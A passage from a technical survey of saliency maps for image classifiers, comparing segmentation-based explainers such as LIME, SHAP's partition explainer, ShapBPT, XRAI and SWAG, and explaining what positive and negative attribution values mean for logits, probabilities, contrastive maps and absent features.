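| Segments | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Grid of 4 × 4 cells | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes and one background segment | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes with a 10 × 10 grid between them | 0.39 | 0.08 |

Quickshift scored well on deletion but poorly on insertion, because the network's confidence fell soon after the first segments disappeared and recovered only when nearly the whole page was back. This would happen if the network couldn't recognise a page covered in irregular black fragments, whichever segments were missing. The tests also removed each segmentation method's own segments, so the rows differ in the shape of the holes as well as the quality of the ranking.

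Text boxes did best, but adding a single segment for the background cut their insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18. The likely reason is that text boxes alone never hide the paper between them, which keeps the page recognisable. If so, the high score partly reflects what stayed visible. (Telnoff and colleagues argue that the coarse grid mixes useful content with background, citing a deletion score of 0.389. Their own table gives 0.126, so this argument is weaker than it looks.)

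The strongest evidence for text boxes is that they exposed a shortcut that SLIC's segments mostly hid, the identification codes. Earlier research had estimated that these codes affect 25% to 50% of predictions on this dataset. On one page, the code ranked first with text boxes and 71st with SLIC. The comparison is a little one-sided, because Telnoff and colleagues looked only at the 15 pages where the code ranked first with text boxes, and didn't count pages where SLIC found a code that the boxes missed. It still shows that a map can hide a shortcut just because of how the software divided the page.

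### Splitting segments with the Owen formula

Once LIME has started, it can't correct a bad partition. SHAP's partition explainer instead starts with the whole image, cuts it in two at the midpoint of its longer side, and then keeps cutting the pieces that seem to matter most.

To assign values, it uses the Owen value, an extension of the Shapley value to parts that belong to groups. When the formula calculates the value of a pixel, it can show or hide the pixels in other groups only as whole blocks. Rashid and colleagues write the rule for repeated two-way splits as

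$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1) & \text{if } T \text{ splits into } T_1 \text{ and } T_2\\[6pt] \dfrac{v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)}{|T|} & \text{if } T \text{ does not split}\end{cases}$$

Here $T_1$ is the half that contains pixel $i$, $Q$ is the set of pixels already visible, and $|T|$ is the number of pixels in $T$. The calculation starts with $T$ as the whole image and $Q$ empty. At each split, it averages the case where the other half is visible and the case where it is hidden.

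In the four-pixel example, the first cut gives {1, 2} and {3, 4}, which contribute 4 and −1. The formula divides each contribution equally among the segment's pixels, so the map is (2, 2, −0.5, −0.5), which adds up to 3. A LIME map would instead give every pixel its segment's full value. Cutting both halves again gives (2, 2, 2, −3), and pixel 3 now has the right sign. The calculation needs 12 of the 16 possible copies of the image, leaving out, for example, the one that shows only pixels 1 and 3.

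Not counting the runs on the full and empty images, splitting every segment once takes 2 runs, twice takes 10, three times takes 42 and four times takes 170. Reaching single pixels in a 224-by-224 image takes about 16 rounds, or nearly three billion runs. The software therefore has a fixed budget of runs and splits the segment with the highest total value first. This order can leave cancellation undetected. In our example, the software would split {1, 2} before {3, 4}, because 4 is larger than −1. If the budget then ran out, pixel 3 would stay blue.

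### ShapBPT

Straight cuts rarely follow the outline of an object, so the partition explainer may need many of them to separate a bird from the sky. ShapBPT, the method of Rashid and colleagues, uses the same formula with a different set of cuts. It first builds a binary partition tree from the bottom up, starting with single pixels and repeatedly merging the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

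$$\text{(colour range)}^2 \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

all measured on the merged region. The colour term keeps different colours apart, and the area term stops one region from absorbing everything early. The explainer then starts at the top and undoes the merges one at a time, wherever the values are highest. Without the colour term, the best overlap between map and object fell by 24%. Without the perimeter term, it fell by 4%.

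Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with SHAP's partition explainer, LIME, Grad-CAM and several gradient methods in seven experiments that covered ordinary photos, faces and hazelnut defects. ShapBPT had the best average results, but it didn't lead on every measure. In the experiment with 574 photos and a ResNet-50, the partition explainer did slightly better on insertion and ShapBPT did slightly better on deletion. Grad-CAM matched ShapBPT's overlap with the labelled object.

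A method that follows colour edges has an advantage in overlap tests, whatever the classifier uses. To avoid this, Rashid and colleagues made an artificial classifier whose score is the visible share of the labelled object's pixels, so the correct answer is the object's outline. ShapBPT beat the partition explainer at every budget, so it finds an object with fewer runs of the classifier when the classifier relies on exactly that object. But the experiment doesn't show how well ShapBPT does when a classifier relies on something without a clear outline, such as the texture of grass.

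In a further study, 20 graduate students ranked four maps for each of four photos by how helpful they were for understanding the prediction.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| SHAP's partition explainer | 6% | 3.24 |

ShapBPT's lead over the partition explainer is clear, but its leads over Grad-CAM and LIME are not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.079 and 0.092). The students said they liked its crisp, uncluttered look, but a map can look crisp and still misrepresent the classifier.

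### O-Shap and DSEG-LIME

Colour is a poor guide to which regions have similar effects on the score. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) therefore merges regions by their classifier scores. It starts with regions enclosed by sharp edges in the image. It runs the classifier on each region alone, with the rest of the image filled in, and merges neighbours with similar scores. It then computes Owen values on the resulting tree.

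This works well in the four-pixel example. If each pixel starts as its own region, the pixels score 0, 0, 2 and −3 on their own. Pixels 1 and 2 merge first, then pixel 3 joins them, so the last two segments are {1, 2, 3} and {4}, with values 6 and −3. Dividing each segment's value equally among its pixels gives the correct Shapley values, (2, 2, 2, −3), after a single split.

But pixels 1 and 2 merged only because each scored 0 alone. An irrelevant pixel would also have scored 0 and could have merged with either of them. The example also shows a gap in a proof by Zhou and colleagues. The proof is meant to show that their merging always produces a consistent tree, in which a segment that the classifier recognises as a dog never belongs to a larger segment that it doesn't recognise as one. It assumes that a merged segment's score is the average of its parts' scores, but pixels 1 and 2 score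 0 separately and 4 together.

On a standard set of labelled photos, O-Shap had an average overlap of 0.34 with the objects, compared with 0.28 for SHAP. SHAP was better at matching rectangles drawn around the objects, scoring 0.61 against O-Shap's 0.47. O-Shap took about 2.5 seconds per image on a ResNet-50, compared with 3.7 for SHAP.

In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab and colleagues propose DSEG-LIME, which gets its segments from SAM. It discards segments smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, with a car, for example, above its doors and windows. The top level of the tree becomes the partition, and any leftover pixels join the nearest segment. LIME then scores these segments. If the user wants more detail, the method splits the most important segments into their parts and runs LIME again.

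Knab and colleagues tested DSEG-LIME on 100 photos with about 21 segments each, and tuned SLIC, Quickshift, Felzenszwalb's method and watershed (which grows regions as if flooding a landscape) to produce a similar number. Hiding the highlighted segments changed the prediction for 72 photos with DSEG-LIME and for 33 to 44 with the other methods. Showing only the highlighted segments preserved the prediction for 77 photos with DSEG-LIME and for 68 to 79 with the others. DSEG-LIME did much better on the first test and about average on the second, but it also highlighted a somewhat larger area, which makes the first test easier to pass.

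These results come from the top level of the tree alone, so they don't test the splitting. The method took about 28 seconds per photo, the same as Quickshift and nearly twice as long as the rest. Knab and colleagues say that its advantage was smaller on networks with smaller input images, such as ResNet, and that the method may do badly where finding meaningful regions takes expert knowledge.

In the DSEG-LIME paper's study of 87 online participants, DSEG-LIME's maps got an average rating of 4.16 out of 5. Maps made with Felzenszwalb's segmentation method came second, with 3.25. People evidently like maps that highlight whole objects, and they would like them even if the classifier had used only part of the object, such as a dog's ears.

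### XRAI: pixel values first, regions second

Other methods compute a value for every pixel, then combine the values within each region. The pixel values don't depend on the partition, so trying a different partition requires no further runs of the classifier.

*XRAI* (2019) combines integrated gradients with Felzenszwalb's segmentation:

1. Divide the image into segments several times, from fine to coarse, so that the segments overlap. Expand each one by 5 pixels to include its edges.
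2. Compute integrated gradients from a black and a white baseline. Using both avoids giving dark pixels too little credit.
3. Start with an empty mask. Add the segment with the highest total attribution per pixel, counting only pixels that are not yet in the mask.
4. Repeat until the mask covers the image. The order in which pixels join gives their ranking.

A user can then display, say, the top 5% of the image. *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (2022) notes that other pixel-level methods can replace integrated gradients in this procedure.

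Overlap between segments can reduce the effect of cancellation. For example, suppose a black baseline gives four pixels the attributions (2, 2, 2, −3), and the overlapping segments are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. The first two segments tie with an average of 2, so XRAI could add {1, 2} first. Only pixel 3 is new in {2, 3}, and its attribution is also 2, so it joins next. Pixel 4 comes last with −3. XRAI thus correctly ranks pixel 3 above pixel 4, although no segment contains pixel 3 alone.

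XRAI justifies the sums by completeness, the property that integrated gradients add up to the change in score. This makes a segment's total a reasonable estimate of its contribution, but not an exact one. Hiding pixels 1 and 2 in the four-pixel image lowers the score by 4, which matches their total attribution. Hiding only pixel 1 also lowers the score by 4, but pixel 1's attribution is 2.

### Sums, averages and absolute values

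Adding up the pixel values in each segment favours large segments, while averaging them favours small ones. Suppose a sky segment has 10,000 pixels with an attribution of 0.001 each, and a bird's eye has 400 pixels with 0.02 each. The sky ranks first by total, with 10 against the eye's 8, but the eye ranks first by average, with a value 20 times as high. LIME's values behave roughly like totals, and XRAI ranks segments by the average.

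The treatment of negative values matters just as much. Hartley and colleagues take absolute values before averaging. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, average first and then take the absolute value. The two orders rank the segments of the four-pixel image differently:

| Calculation | Segment {1, 2} | Segment {3, 4} |
|---|---|---|
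| Absolute values, then average | 2 | 2.5 |
| Average, then absolute value | 2 | 0.5 |

Taking absolute values first ranks {3, 4} higher because both of its pixels have strong effects. Averaging first mostly cancels these effects. Hinns and Martens want this cancellation because it ranks segments whose pixels' effects mostly have the same sign above segments with mixed, noisy signs. They compare named parts, such as "mane" or "watermark", across many photos to find shortcuts, so ignoring random noise is useful. But a part with strong evidence both for and against the class would also rank lower. Taking absolute values first keeps such a part visible, though it also turns random noise into apparent importance. Neither calculation preserves the sign of the effect.

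SWAG, the method of Hartley and colleagues, uses about 300 SLIC segments and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network. It needs only one forward and one backward pass. On a ResNet-50, it took 0.18 seconds per image, while LIME took 4.8 and XRAI about 31. Its deletion score of 0.119 was slightly better than LIME's 0.125 and XRAI's 0.137.

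Much of that result depends on guided backpropagation. Hartley and colleagues call it only marginally better than the plain gradient, but SWAG scored 0.190 on the same network with the plain gradient. Replacing the gradient with a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, gave 0.188, so on this test averaging plain gradients over segments was no better than marking the edges in the photo.

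More segments gave better deletion scores, but beyond 200 to 300 the maps became worse at locating objects.

### Why pooled maps are more stable

Two networks trained separately for the same task can give quite different gradient maps for the same photo. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, reduce the difference by giving every pixel its segment's average gradient.

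The argument is short. Let $\delta$ be the pixel-by-pixel difference between two maps, and $\bar\delta$ the difference after averaging over the same segments. Then

$$\|\delta\|^2 - \|\bar\delta\|^2 = \sum_{S} |S|\,\mathrm{Var}_S(\delta)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of pixels in segment $S$ and $\mathrm{Var}_S(\delta)$ is the variance of the difference inside it. A variance can't be negative, so averaging never moves the maps further apart. For example, if two networks give a pair of pixels the values (5, −1) and (1, 3), the maps disagree by 4 at each pixel. After averaging, both maps are (2, 2).

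This holds for any partition, even one that treats the whole image as a single segment, where each map would have one colour and contain no information about location. Stability alone is therefore a poor reason to prefer a map, and must be weighed against the faithfulness lost. Gong and colleagues measured this loss on 200 photos, using the same number of groups for each way of dividing the image. Scores are percentages.

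| Test | Single pixels | Superpixels | Squares | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, insertion (higher is better) | 54.2 | 62.9 | 58.0 | 42.9 |
| Plain gradient, deletion (lower is better) | 14.0 | 13.8 | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Integrated gradients, insertion | 60.5 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 49.3 |
| Integrated gradients, deletion | 11.3 | 13.4 | 18.5 | 21.2 |

Superpixels scored better than squares and random groups in every row, so boundaries that follow the image help. Compared with single pixels, superpixels improved insertion scores for both methods but worsened deletion scores for integrated gradients. Gong and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 2,000 segments for full-sized photos. LIME's usual 1,000 copies are far too few for that many segments, but using them adds almost no computation to a gradient map.

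They also tried several superpixel algorithms and found that the choice made little difference to how the maps looked. The documents study found large differences between algorithms, but it used LIME, where the segments also determine the classifier's input. Pihlgren and Främling likewise found that, for methods that hide parts of the image, the segmentation affected quality more than the choice of method did.

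The value of a more stable map depends on the question. A scientist who wants to know which signs of a disease appear in eye scans should prefer a map that doesn't change with each training run. An engineer debugging one network needs to see that network's quirks, which averaging may remove. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that instability is less of a problem in debugging.

### Do segments impose human ideas on the classifier?

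Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2024), in *Reasoning with trees*, argue that segmentation introduces a human bias. Segments that match what people see as objects make a map easier to understand, but a classifier may rely on something that people wouldn't outline, such as a faint texture across half the picture. A map made of object-shaped segments can attribute the prediction only to objects, so it will look sensible even if the classifier relies on such a texture.

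They tested this by building two kinds of segment trees. One used an edge detector designed to match human judgement, and the other used pixel-level gradient maps of the classifier itself. They then hid the regions that each method selected and recorded how often the predicted class changed. For their best-performing settings, the results were:

| Dataset and network | Segments from image edges | Segments from gradients |
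|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, VGG-16 | 51% | 63% |
| Cats and dogs, ResNet-18 | 41% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 44% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 39% | 41% |

The segments based on the classifier did better each time, though with another group of settings they did worse in one of the four comparisons. Hartley and colleagues found something similar with LIME on a ResNet-50, where the deletion score improved from 0.126 with ordinary SLIC segments to 0.099 with segments drawn from gradients alone. Both results support the criticism that image-based segments miss some of what the classifier uses. But any errors in the gradient map carry over to segments drawn from it, and Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues admit that such segments are less intuitive for people.

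The usual argument for segments is that single pixels carry little meaning for either a person or the network. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, looked for the smallest part of an image that preserves the prediction with a chosen level of confidence. They found superpixels more effective than single pixels, which tend to produce scattered, noisy selections. Zhou and colleagues explain that a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels, so removing one pixel from a dog's nose may change nothing. Testing pixels one at a time can therefore make the nose look unimportant, even though removing all of it changes the prediction.

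Hartley and colleagues found that single pixels did better in one test and segments in another, with lower scores being better in both. In the deletion test on a ResNet-50, guided backpropagation scored 0.074 when they ranked single pixels and 0.119 when they averaged it over SLIC segments. They also retrained the network after removing pixels, to check whether the remaining pixels still contained enough information to recognise the class. In that test, on photos of dog breeds, single pixels scored 0.435 and segments 0.320. Removing scattered pixels disrupts a network that wasn't trained on such images, but a retrained network can use the neighbouring pixels instead.

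The reply justifies grouping pixels, but not any particular grouping. Outlines of whole objects are the riskiest choice for finding shortcuts, because a watermark or a patch of background texture may not get its own segment. It would be safer to make the map with several partitions and distrust any colour that changes between them. Averaging the maps can also help. The three ways of pairing the four pixels gave (4, 4, −1, −1), (4, −1, 4, −1) and (−1, 4, 4, −1). Each has one pixel's sign wrong, but their average, about (2.3, 2.3, 2.3, −1), has every sign right.

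## What positive and negative values mean

In a signed map, a positive value roughly means that the pixel or segment supported the target class, and a negative value means it opposed the class. The exact meaning depends on the method, and two correct maps of the same image can give a pixel opposite signs.

For example, the darkness of the fourth pixel in (1, 1, 1, 0) is evidence for the class, and integrated gradients with a white baseline gives that pixel +3. The plain gradient gives it −3 because brightening the pixel would lower the score. It would be wrong to read the −3 as evidence against the class.

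### The sign in each method

| Method | What a negative value means |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Brightening the pixel slightly would lower the score |
| Integrated gradients | Changing the pixel from its baseline value to its actual value lowered the score |
| Occlusion | Covering the patch raised the score |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Showing the segment instead of the fill lowered the score, on average over the copies |
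| Standard Grad-CAM | Does not occur |
| RISE | Does not occur when the score is a probability |

Each pixel in a colour photo has a red, a green and a blue value, and the gradient for each can be positive or negative. Raising the red value might increase the score for "school bus" while raising the blue value lowers it, so adding the three gradients can cancel out a strong effect.

A gradient's sign may also hold only for inputs very close to the image. *Data Provenance as Automatic Differentiation* (2025) uses a 3-by-3 grid of numbers as an example, where the central number $x_5$ enters the score as $x_5 - x_5x_2$. The score's slope with respect to $x_5$ is $1 - x_2$, which is negative at $x_2 = 2$ but would be positive at $x_2 = 0.5$.

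RISE could have a sign if the software subtracted the average score over all masks. For the four-pixel image, that would turn (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, −1) into (1, 1, 1, −1.5). Grad-CAM has negative values until its last step, the ReLU, sets them to zero. Some variants apply a ReLU before adding up the channels. If one channel contributes 3 to a cell and another −5, Grad-CAM gives 0, because the total is −2, while these variants give 3. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, argues for adding first, because only a positive total means that the cell helped the class.

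### Red and blue along edges

Gradient maps often have positive and negative values side by side along an edge. Image networks contain filters that respond to contrast, with positive weights on some pixels and negative weights on their neighbours. The simplest such filter has the score $a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ are neighbouring pixels. If $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$, the score is 0.6.

| Map | Bright pixel $a$ | Dark pixel $b$ |
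|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Integrated gradients, mid-grey baseline | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | −0.1 | 0.7 |

The filter responds to the difference between the pixels, so neither pixel alone is evidence for or against anything. A thin negative line next to a thin positive one is therefore weak evidence that the classifier counts the dark side of the edge against the class. Only the grey baseline gives both pixels a positive value here. The gradient sums to zero over a segment that contains both pixels, even though the edge is the only evidence.

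### Logit or probability

The sign also depends on whether the map explains the logit or the probability. Suppose a classifier has two classes, husky and wolf, and a patch of grey fur raises the husky logit from 1.5 to 2 and the wolf logit from 1 to 2. A map of the husky logit gives the patch +0.5. But the probability of husky falls from about 0.62 to 0.50, so a map of that probability gives the patch about −0.12.

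Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (the first author is a different Cai), state the general condition. Let $\xi_c$ be the amount that a feature adds to the logit of the target class $c$, and $\xi_k$ the amount it adds to the logit of a rival $k$. They call the feature a weak positive contributor if

$$1 < \exp(\xi_c) < \mathbb{E}_{k \neq c}\big[\exp(\xi_k)\big]$$

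The expectation is an average over the rivals, weighted by their probabilities when the feature is absent. By the theorem, such a feature lowers the target's probability even though it raises the target's logit.

The proof is easiest to follow with odds, the target's probability divided by that of all its rivals together:

$$\frac{P_c}{1 - P_c} = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{k \neq c}\exp(S_k)}$$

Adding the feature multiplies the numerator of the odds by $\exp(\xi_c)$ and the denominator by the weighted average of the $\exp(\xi_k)$. If that average is larger than $\exp(\xi_c)$, the odds fall, and so does the probability. In the example above, the numerator grows by a factor of 1.65 and the denominator by 2.72, so the odds fall from 1.65 to 1.

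With more than one rival, the sign depends on which rivals are strong. Suppose the patch adds 0.5 to the target's logit, 1 to a first rival's and nothing to a second's. This multiplies their exponentiated logits by about 1.65, 2.72 and 1. The patch raises the target's probability if 1.65 is more than the average of the rivals' factors, weighted by their probabilities without the patch. If the rivals are equally probable, the average is 1.86 and the patch lowers the target's probability. If the first rival has only a fifth of the rivals' combined probability, the average is 1.34 and the patch raises the target's probability.

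Negative values on the target object therefore don't prove that a map is bad. But the theorem can't show which negative values on a real map are of this kind, because it assumes that the feature's true effects are known and that the feature can be removed perfectly.

### Which of the two to explain

One argument against using logits is that the signs of their attributions are partly arbitrary. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them changes no probability. If we add $5x_4$ to the logit of every class in the four-pixel example, the predictions stay the same, but pixel 4's attribution changes from −3 to +2. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on a real network by adding an amount that depends on one corner of a late layer. This badly distorted the Grad-CAM maps of the logits but did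 not change the maps of the probabilities.

That network was altered on purpose, but ordinary training doesn't prevent a similar shift, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) also favours probabilities, arguing that anyone who treats the logits as the network's real output should train it with a loss written in terms of logits.

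Maps of probabilities have a different weakness, which follows from a theorem in Cai's paper. Let $E_k$ be the Grad-CAM map for the logit of class $k$ before the ReLU. By the chain rule, the map for the probability of class $c$ is

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = P_c \sum_{k \neq c} P_k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

(One line of the printed proof has the signs reversed, but this final formula is correct.) Each term subtracts another class's map from the target class's map, which removes regions that contribute equally to both classes. In Cai's photo of a cat and a boxer dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlights the dog, but the probability map doesn't.

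But if the network is nearly certain, every $P_k$ is close to zero and the whole map fades. A ResNet-18 gave one photo a probability of more than $1 - 10^{-15}$ for "axolotl", and the probability map failed to highlight the animal. Taking the logarithm of the probability doesn't help Grad-CAM, because it only divides the map by $P_c$. Cai proposes explaining the sum of the logit and the log-probability. This keeps the map from fading, but the logit term brings back the arbitrary shift.

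In experiments, the best output to explain depended on the attribution method. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), Grad-CAM and its relatives did better with probabilities, and methods like integrated gradients did better with logits. Plain gradient methods varied a lot.

### Why A and not B

A contrastive map explains why the classifier prefers one class to another. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) phrases the question as "Why P, rather than Q?" and answers it without changing the image. A simple way to make such a map is to explain the difference between two logits, $S_A - S_B$. This difference doesn't level off as the predicted probability nears 1, and any amount added to both logits cancels out.

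For gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values, the contrastive map is just the map for A minus the map for B. Suppose the four-pixel classifier has a rival class with the logit $4x_1x_2 + 3x_3$. Integrated gradients from a black baseline gives:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2 | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Rival | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Target minus rival | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 |

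Pixels 1 and 2 disappear from the contrastive map because they support both classes equally. Pixel 3 supports the target class, A, but it supports the rival class, B, more, so its value becomes negative. A negative value in this kind of map means that a pixel favours B over A, but not necessarily that it counts against A.

The choice of B therefore matters. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, point out that fur texture may explain why a photo shows a husky and not a shih-tzu, but not why it shows a dog and not a cat. They also distinguish single classes from groups, so someone could ask why a network chose "sports car" over "convertible" or over a group of other vehicles. To test a contrastive map, they hide the highlighted pixels in steps and track the difference between the two classes' probabilities. An older measure multiplies prediction scores, so a map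 could get a poor result just because class B had a low score from the start.

Someone with no particular rival in mind can use a map of the target's probability, which compares the target with all its rivals at once. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) repeated earlier work on this approach and extended it to vision transformers. Some methods needed changes first, such as removing their ReLUs, because deleting negative values hides what favours the rivals.

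### Evidence that is missing from the image

A classifier can also rely on the absence of a feature. A vet might rule out a breed because a dog lacks a certain marking, but a saliency map of the photo would have no marking to colour.

In *What is Missing?* (2026), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish images that contain a green pixel from images that don't. The network learned to lower the "no green" logit whenever it detected green. But when they applied integrated gradients to an image without green, the map for "no green" highlighted the red and blue pixels, which supply a general positive signal, and did not show that the class depends on the absence of green.

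Their solution is to make the map for "no green" on an image that contains a green pixel, which then gets a negative value. (Their figures show positive values in blue and negative ones in red, the reverse of the usual colours.) The same thing happens in the four-pixel example. With a black baseline, the map of (1, 1, 1, 0) doesn't show the effect of pixel 4. The effect appears only when that pixel is white, as a value of −3.

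A white baseline also reveals it, because pixel 4 has a fixed position. This could work for handwritten digits too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Image Recognition via Enhanced Slot-attention Based Classifier*, give the example of a 7, which is not a 2 partly because it has no horizontal line at the bottom. A map could mark the empty space where that line would be. An object missing from a photograph usually has no fixed position to mark.

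To check whether ordinary image classifiers use absences, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most strongly activated each unit in a network's last layers. They then covered a corner of each image with a patch that suppresses the unit. In a ResNet-50, this lowered average activation from 0.18 to 0.03, while a random patch lowered it only to 0.16. The effect was much smaller in a vision transformer, where the suppressing patch lowered activation from −0.14 to −0.24 and a random patch lowered it to −0.18. Some of the suppressing patches came from similar classes. For example, one unit that matters for "Border Collie" responded less when the image contained parts of a Leonberger, another dog breed.

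This can hide a shortcut from anyone who looks only at maps of the predicted class. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on photos of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch next to it and no malignant one did. They then tried to stop the networks from relying on the patch by penalising attributions on it during training. The table shows the share of test photos each network classified correctly.

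| Maps penalised in training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| "Benign" only | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| "Benign" and "malignant" | 74% | 88% | 43% |

When only the "benign" maps were penalised, the network still treated the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. This was visible in the "malignant" map of a benign photo, where the patch had a negative value. Penalising both maps helped, and on photos without patches the network became as accurate as one trained on unbiased data. But adding a patch still cut its accuracy on malignant lesions from 88% to 43%, so Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that they removed the bias seems too strong.

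Making maps for images of other classes roughly doubled the computation needed for training here. A negative value in such a map can be noise, so it is safer to confirm the effect by adding the suspected object to an image and measuring how the score changes.

### Testing whether negative values are right

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested signs against outlines of animals in photos and of disease in chest X-rays. If $a$ is the share of a map's positive total that lies inside the outline and $b$ is the share of its negative total there, their score is

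$$\frac{a + (1 - b)}{2}$$

A map gets a perfect score of 1 by this standard when all its positive values are inside and all its negative values are outside. Across 11 networks and three datasets, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and a related method called GradientSHAP all scored between 0.495 and 0.504.

Cedro and Chlebus describe 0.5 as the score of a random map, but the formula gives 0.5 whenever $a = b$. For example, a map with 90% of its positive values and 90% of its negative values on a cat would score 0.5. So the result shows only that positive and negative values were split between object and background in the same proportions, which pairs of opposite values along edges would produce. The test also assumes that negative values belong outside the object, which is false for weak positive contributors. A method that scores 16-by-16 patches by swapping them between images did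 better on one X-ray dataset, with results up to 0.61, but stayed near 0.5 on the other two.

A sign can be tested more directly against the classifier's own behaviour. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) explains a vision transformer with a surrogate model that sorts parts of images into groups, such as bus windows or wheels. Each group has a positive or negative sign for a class. To check the signs, the researchers added up each group's values in signed attribution maps of the class logit and compared the total with that of the same shape moved elsewhere in the image. The table shows how often the two totals differed in the expected direction, first for "beagle" and then for "school bus". Chance is 50%.

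| Groups and images | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Positive groups, images of the class | 84%, 85% | 60%, 69% |
| Negative groups, images of similar classes | 70%, 65% | 52%, 54% |
| Negative groups, random other images | 53%, 49.5% | 47%, 48% |

Positive signs passed with both methods, but negative signs passed only with AttnLRP on images of similar classes, such as other dog breeds or road vehicles. Replacing a group's pixels with those of another image gave a similar pattern. Positive groups beat the moved shape 66% and 63% of the time, and negative groups did so 61% and 57% of the time on similar classes. Using the average colour as the replacement lowered the negative groups' figures to 53% and 55%.

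Tredowicz and colleagues suggest that negative evidence is harder to confirm because "not a beagle" means that some other class won, and the winner changes from image to image. The difference between logits and probabilities may add to the problem, because their surrogate imitates the transformer's final decision, which also depends on the other classes' logits, while the attribution maps explain the logit of one class. The red side of a fire engine could make "school bus" lose without lowering the "school bus" logit. A failed test may also mean that the surrogate has the sign wrong, so these results don't show that negative values in attribution maps are generally false.

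They repeated the replacement test on a chest X-ray classifier with a single logit per disease and no rival classes. For two conditions, negative groups still beat the moved shape only 61% and 56% of the time, compared with 68% and 70% for positive groups. Their explanation is that evidence against a disease is spread over all the healthy tissue, so replacing one region removes little of it.

Sound recordings pose similar difficulties. *TRACE* (2026) computes signed Shapley values for models that answer yes-or-no questions about audio. When the right answer was "no", the relevant sound's value had the expected sign in only two of five models. The test excluded questions about sounds that never occur, because the recording has no relevant section to score.

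### Discarding negative values or keeping them

Discarding negative values can make a map more useful for locating objects. In Selvaraju and colleagues' Grad-CAM experiments, removing the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, made the maps much worse at locating objects. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) used attributions from four image-and-text models to predict which object people look at while they hear a sentence. Setting negative values to zero reproduced the human pattern with all four models. Shifting all the values upwards, which keeps the order of the negative ones, worked with three, and the raw values worked with none.

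Neither result is about faithfulness. In the gaze study, the version without negative values was also rescaled to sum to one, while the raw values were not. This may explain part of that version's advantage.

Keeping negative values preserves information about the score. The four-pixel map (2, 2, 2, −3) adds up to the score of 3, but without its negative value it would add up to 6. Cai and colleagues show that negative pixels can also form recognisable shapes. The negative pixels formed a 1 in a handwritten 7 and a 4 in a 9, showing which other digit the network found in the same strokes. Networks retrained on digits without the 90% of pixels with the highest integrated gradients still classified 97% correctly, compared with 79% after random removal. The remaining pixels evidently contain a lot of information about the digit, though the original network may not have used all of it.

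Taking absolute values keeps strong negative pixels visible but loses their direction. In the backdoor benchmark, plain gradient methods needed absolute values to do well. This makes sense because the sign of a gradient only shows whether a pixel would have to get brighter or darker to raise the score.

A more ambitious option is to build the sign into the classifier. Wang and colleagues train a network whose scores come directly from its maps, and a setting chosen before training determines whether those maps show evidence for each class or against it. Getting both kinds of map requires training two networks, so the positive and negative maps explain different networks.

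The simplest way to check a negative region in an existing classifier's map is to hide the region with several fills and see whether the score rises. In the four-pixel example, blackening pixel 4 raises the score from 3 to 6 and greying it raises the score to 4.5, so the sign is negative with both fills. The check should use the same output as the map, whether logit or probability, because hiding the patch in the two-class example would lower the target's logit but raise its probability.

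## Turning values into colours

To display an attribution map, software usually combines the colour channels into one value per pixel, keeps or drops the sign, clips extreme values, rescales the rest, applies a colour scale and lays the result over the photograph. Each step can change what a reader concludes, even though the attributions stay the same. The four-pixel image's integrated gradients from a black baseline, (2, 2, 2, −3), illustrate most of these effects.

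### Combining the colour channels

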